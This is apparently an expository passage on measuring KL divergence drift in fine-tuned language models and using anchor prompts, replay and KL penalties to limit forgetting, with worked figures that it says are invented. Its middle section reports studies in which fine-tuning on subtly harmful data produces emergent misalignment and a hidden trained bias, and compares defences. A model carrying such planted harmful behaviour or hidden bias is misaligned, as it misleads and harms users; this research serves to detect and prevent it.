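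Task scores on the same prompts complete the record. The figures below are invented to show how the measurements work together.

| Prompt set | Mean reverse KL (nats per response) | 95th percentile | Mean forward KL | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 71% | 71% |
| French questions | 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 64% | 58% |

On the Python problems, the policy has learned to begin its replies with a cheerful phrase. If the reference policy did this in 1% of replies and the trained policy does it in 99%, the KL is 0.98 log 99, or 4.5 nats, even if the code that follows is identical. A developer who rejected any model above 1 nat would reject this one for a harmless change of style.

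On the French questions, the policy now answers about one prompt in ten in English. Accuracy has fallen by six points, although the mean reverse KL is a ninth of the Python figure. The problem is visible in the 95th percentile of the reverse KL. It is also visible in the forward KL, because the policy now assigns very low probability to the reference policy's French answers on those prompts.

Benchmark scores can miss drift that is visible in the KL divergence. Suppose training lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.55, with all the rest on one wrong answer. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats, but a benchmark that takes the most probable answer still marks the model right. A user whose application samples its answers now gets the wrong one 45% of the time, up from 5%. Scores also don't cover requests with no single right answer, such as a letter or advice, unless someone judges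 the responses.

Measuring the KL on a domain's own prompts also gives a guarantee without any density ratio. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* limits the change in average reward on an earlier task to

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,k},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $k$ is the forward KL per token on that task's prompts. For answers marked 0 or 1 and responses of up to 500 tokens, keeping accuracy within ten points requires a $k$ of at most 0.00004 nats. Few useful training runs will stay that close to the reference policy, so developers will usually need the scores to find out whether the drift did any damage.

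### How many probes a rare prompt needs

Domain sets cover only the domains that someone thought to include. For everything else, a developer can draw probes (test prompts) at random from real use. If a kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of use, the chance that $n$ random probes all miss it is $0.999^n$. For a 95% chance of including it at least once,

$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.999}\approx 2{,}995,$$

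so the developer needs about 3,000 probes.

One example of a kind of prompt is not enough to estimate its mean divergence, let alone an upper percentile. If that kind makes up 0.1% of use, the developer needs about 15,700 probes for a 95% chance of at least ten examples. If use includes a hundred such kinds, the developer needs about 7,600 probes for a 95% chance of seeing all of them at least once.

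If none of 3,000 randomly sampled requests has a KL above 5 nats, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all requests do. This assumes that the sample represents future use and that the KL estimate for each prompt is accurate. At ten million requests a day, 0.1% would still be 10,000 requests.

Random probing is therefore an inefficient way to study a rare kind of prompt that the developer can already name. Writing or collecting 200 Bengali questions gives much better information about Bengali than 3,000 random prompts, of which only three are in Bengali. Random prompts are most useful for finding kinds of prompt that nobody thought to list.

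### Supervised fine-tuning with and without anchors

The coverage and predictor views disagree about moving the penalty to other prompts. The closest experiments are on emergent misalignment in SFT, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Developers who sell fine-tuning want to prevent this while still letting customers teach the model their own tasks.

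Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. They then asked the model general questions and used another language model to judge whether the answers were harmful and whether they were coherent. They also tested it on new questions from the training domain, where a harmful answer shows that the model learned the task.

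One safeguard was a KL penalty on the training data. Another mixed in ordinary requests from many domains with good answers, equal to 5% of the training data. In a variant, the original model wrote the answers. Training on text sampled from the reference policy minimises forward KL on average, so this variant works as a noisy KL penalty on anchor prompts. A third version selected the examples to which earlier misaligned models had assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and removed refusals. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

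| Training | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% ordinary examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% ordinary prompts, answered by the original model | 2.4% | 37.2% | 12.9% |
| 5% selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

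The KL penalty on the training data reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions by more than 90%. This counts against the strongest form of the coverage view, since those questions were far from the data on which Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty. But with the penalty, the model learned only about half as much of the trained behaviour. The added examples gave nearly the same protection without weakening that behaviour, as the coverage view predicts. The results don't include KL values for the training prompts, so we can't tell how far wrong the predictor view would have been.

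How much of the trained behaviour was lost in reducing harmful general answers depended on the domain. On insecure code, a penalty coefficient of 0.03 cut harmful general answers from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the trained behaviour almost unchanged. On legal advice, the same coefficient left the rate of harmful general answers at 18.4%, compared with 25.3% without a penalty. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 reduced that rate to 3.0%, but the trained behaviour fell from 22.7% to 9.2%.

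Harmless tasks showed a similar contrast. Kaczér and colleagues built arithmetic problems in which symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, while the KL penalty kept accuracy at 1% or below. Added examples barely affected learning. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalised model did slightly better than plain fine-tuning. The penalty seems to hinder learning most when a task contradicts the model's habits, which answering in Faroese may not do.

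Most of these scores come from single runs, and the general questions resemble the added examples more closely than mathematics or code would. The larger Qwen2.5-32B model needed more of the added prompts. With 5% of prompts answered by the original model, the rate of harmful answers to general questions after medical training fell only from 35.4% to 11.4%, compared with 2.5% under the KL penalty on the training data. With 50%, the rate fell to 0.6%. Kaczér and colleagues warn that a KL penalty is a fragile defence, because a little further training without it lets the misalignment spread.

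Other SFT experiments found less benefit from penalising divergence on the training data. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, models fine-tuned with a KL penalty lost about as much skill in instruction following, mathematics and code as models fine-tuned without it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) trained models to show a hidden bias, adding a reverse KL penalty but no general chat data. The penalty did not change any measure of retained skill or naturalness beyond noise, although the bias took hold more often in two of three cases. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested penalties on KL and on weight changes. Neither made models as robust to new instructions and harder problems as more varied training data with written-out reasoning did.

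Part of the disagreement may come from what each group wanted to protect. Emergent misalignment could come from a general change of character that already shows in the training responses, where a penalty can suppress it, while a loss of mathematical skill might not show there. Testing this conjecture would require KL measurements on both kinds of prompt.

### Replaying text that the model writes

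PPO-ptx changed both the inputs and the loss, so the InstructGPT comparison in the earlier discussion of β left two explanations for PPO-ptx's success. Marek and colleagues separate the two explanations for supervised fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three multiple-choice benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

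Instruction-tuned models are rarely released with their pretraining data, so the experiments used two substitutes. The first was text the model generated when given only the marker that opens a document, which included a medical trial report, a history of Cinderella and the start of a Python program. The second was pretraining text from a different open model, OLMo 3. The experiments applied either a forward KL penalty or ordinary next-word training to each kind of text.

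The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on both kinds of text. Next-word training on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss forces the model to learn a new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only discourages it from changing. The same passages helped or hurt depending on the loss, so the choice of passages wasn't enough by itself. The test did not cover mathematics, languages other than English, or reinforcement learning.

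They also found a case where no choice of anchors prevents forgetting. They pretrained a small model on English and Spanish text, using 17,000 tokens for each of its 6 million parameters, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even with the KL penalty, it could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. Some models designed to be cheap to run have been pretrained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so a developer fine-tuning one of those may have to give up some of an old skill to add a new one.

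Some developers now combine several sources of replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from the open model Nemotron 3 Super. Its replay data included chat and instruction prompts answered by the unmodified model, longer reasoning traces, and part of the model's original post-training data.

### Anchors in reinforcement learning

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. GRPO's usual KL penalty on the current task did not reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. After each task, the paper's method records which weights moved most and penalises further movement in them during later tasks, without using anchor prompts. The paper argues that weights that move more tend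 to have higher Fisher information on the earlier task, if other influences on movement are similar across weights. The method reduced forgetting at three model sizes, but it can protect only skills from training stages whose weight changes the developer recorded.

Kaczér and colleagues ran a small reinforcement-learning test on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GRPO without a penalty raised accuracy on 100 held-out problems from 66% to 91%. With penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy ended at 88%, 78% and 61%, the last below the starting 66%. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised batches of ordinary examples gave 91% with 5% added data and 94% with 20%. These examples didn't slow learning, but the test covered only the trained task, so it can't show whether they protected anything else.

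Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, measured skills other than the one they trained. They trained three small models to pool information in a team where each agent saw part of a table of ratings. To preserve general skills, they penalised divergence from the reference model and also trained on the starting model's responses to general prompts. Scores on GSM8K, MMLU and IFEval changed by between −0.6 and +0.8 points. Chen and colleagues compare the trained models with their starting points, so the stability could come from the penalty, the training on the starting model's responses, or on-policy training itself.

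Sometimes a developer knows which prompts need protection. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), one model learns to act and also follows written instructions to evaluate and refine its actions. Training gradually damaged its ability to follow those instructions, and in every run the score eventually fell to zero. The paper describes two KL penalties, one on the evaluation prompts and one on the refinement prompts, both measured from the starting model, but in the reported experiments the researchers stopped training before the damage became noticeable.

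A developer can also use some of the training prompts as anchors, penalising divergence only on those. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) addresses how training with checkable rewards can narrow the range of answers a model tries. Its method applies ordinary GRPO to most prompts and adds a KL penalty only where narrowing looks unsafe. This avoids the penalty's drawbacks on the other prompts, but like any penalty on training prompts, it does not cover skills missing from those prompts.

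### Choosing anchors

The first anchors to consider are prompts that use the skills post-training added, since these skills lost the most in later training in the Cornell experiments. For a chat assistant, these are instruction following, mathematics and code, in the format that users see. Text that the model writes freely can cover general knowledge without a list of topics. The developer can then measure drift in each domain and add anchors where it remains. The measurement prompts must stay separate from the anchors, because a small KL on prompts the policy has trained on does not show how it behaves on other prompts.

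The number of anchors also matters. In the legal-advice experiment, adding ordinary examples equal to 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the training data reduced harmful general answers from 25.3% to 12.4%, 2.3%, 0.7% and 0.6% respectively. Most of the gain came by 5%, and at 20% the share of incoherent answers rose from 22.7% to 33.4%. When the original model wrote the answers in the added examples, incoherence stayed between 13% and 17% at every amount. Answers from the reference policy therefore seem safer than answers from elsewhere, which agrees with Marek and colleagues' result on borrowed text.

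The direction of the KL also matters. Forward KL rises most when the policy stops giving a response that the reference policy gave, and reverse KL when it starts giving one that the reference policy rarely gave. Forward KL is therefore better for keeping skills, and reverse KL for preventing new bad behaviour.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* uses "forward" for the KL direction that most RLHF papers call reverse. Its penalty uses the policy's own samples, and the paper describes it as a guard against early drift, not as a way to recover answers that the policy has stopped giving. Replaying samples from the reference policy would be a natural way to recover those answers.

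Forward KL also takes less compute on anchors. Developers can sample the reference policy's responses once, before training, and reuse them in every run that starts from that model, whereas reverse KL needs new responses from the policy as it changes. With either one, each anchor response needs a pass through the model being trained and an update. A penalty on the existing training responses takes less compute because it adds only one pass through the reference model. Marek and colleagues found that replay can offset some of its extra compute because it allows a higher learning rate, and so fewer steps, without the forgetting that rate would otherwise cause.

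### What anchors leave exposed

The density-ratio bound also holds with the anchors, instead of the training prompts, as the distribution $D$. Suppose 20% of the anchors are code prompts, in a mix that matches the code requests users send. The average KL on code is then at most five times the anchor average, so an anchor average of 0.004 nats would limit the change in code accuracy to ten points. When code made up 1% of the training prompts, the same guarantee needed a training average of 0.0002 nats. The anchor target is twenty times looser, and it leaves the policy free to change on the prompts where developers want new behaviour.

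To use this bound, developers must log the average KL on the anchor prompts separately. If anchors make up 5% of all prompts and developers log only a combined average of 0.004 nats, the average on the anchors could be as high as 0.08 nats, which weakens the guarantee on code to about 45 points.

As with training prompts, the bound does not cover kinds of prompt that are missing from the anchors. Text that a model writes freely can include almost anything, but a kind of text that makes up 0.1% of its output will appear only about three times in 3,000 samples. Protection can still spread to such prompts through the shared weights, as it seems to have done from freely written text to multiple-choice questions in the Verilog experiment. The developer can find out how far it spreads in a given model only by measuring drift on prompts that are unlike the anchors.
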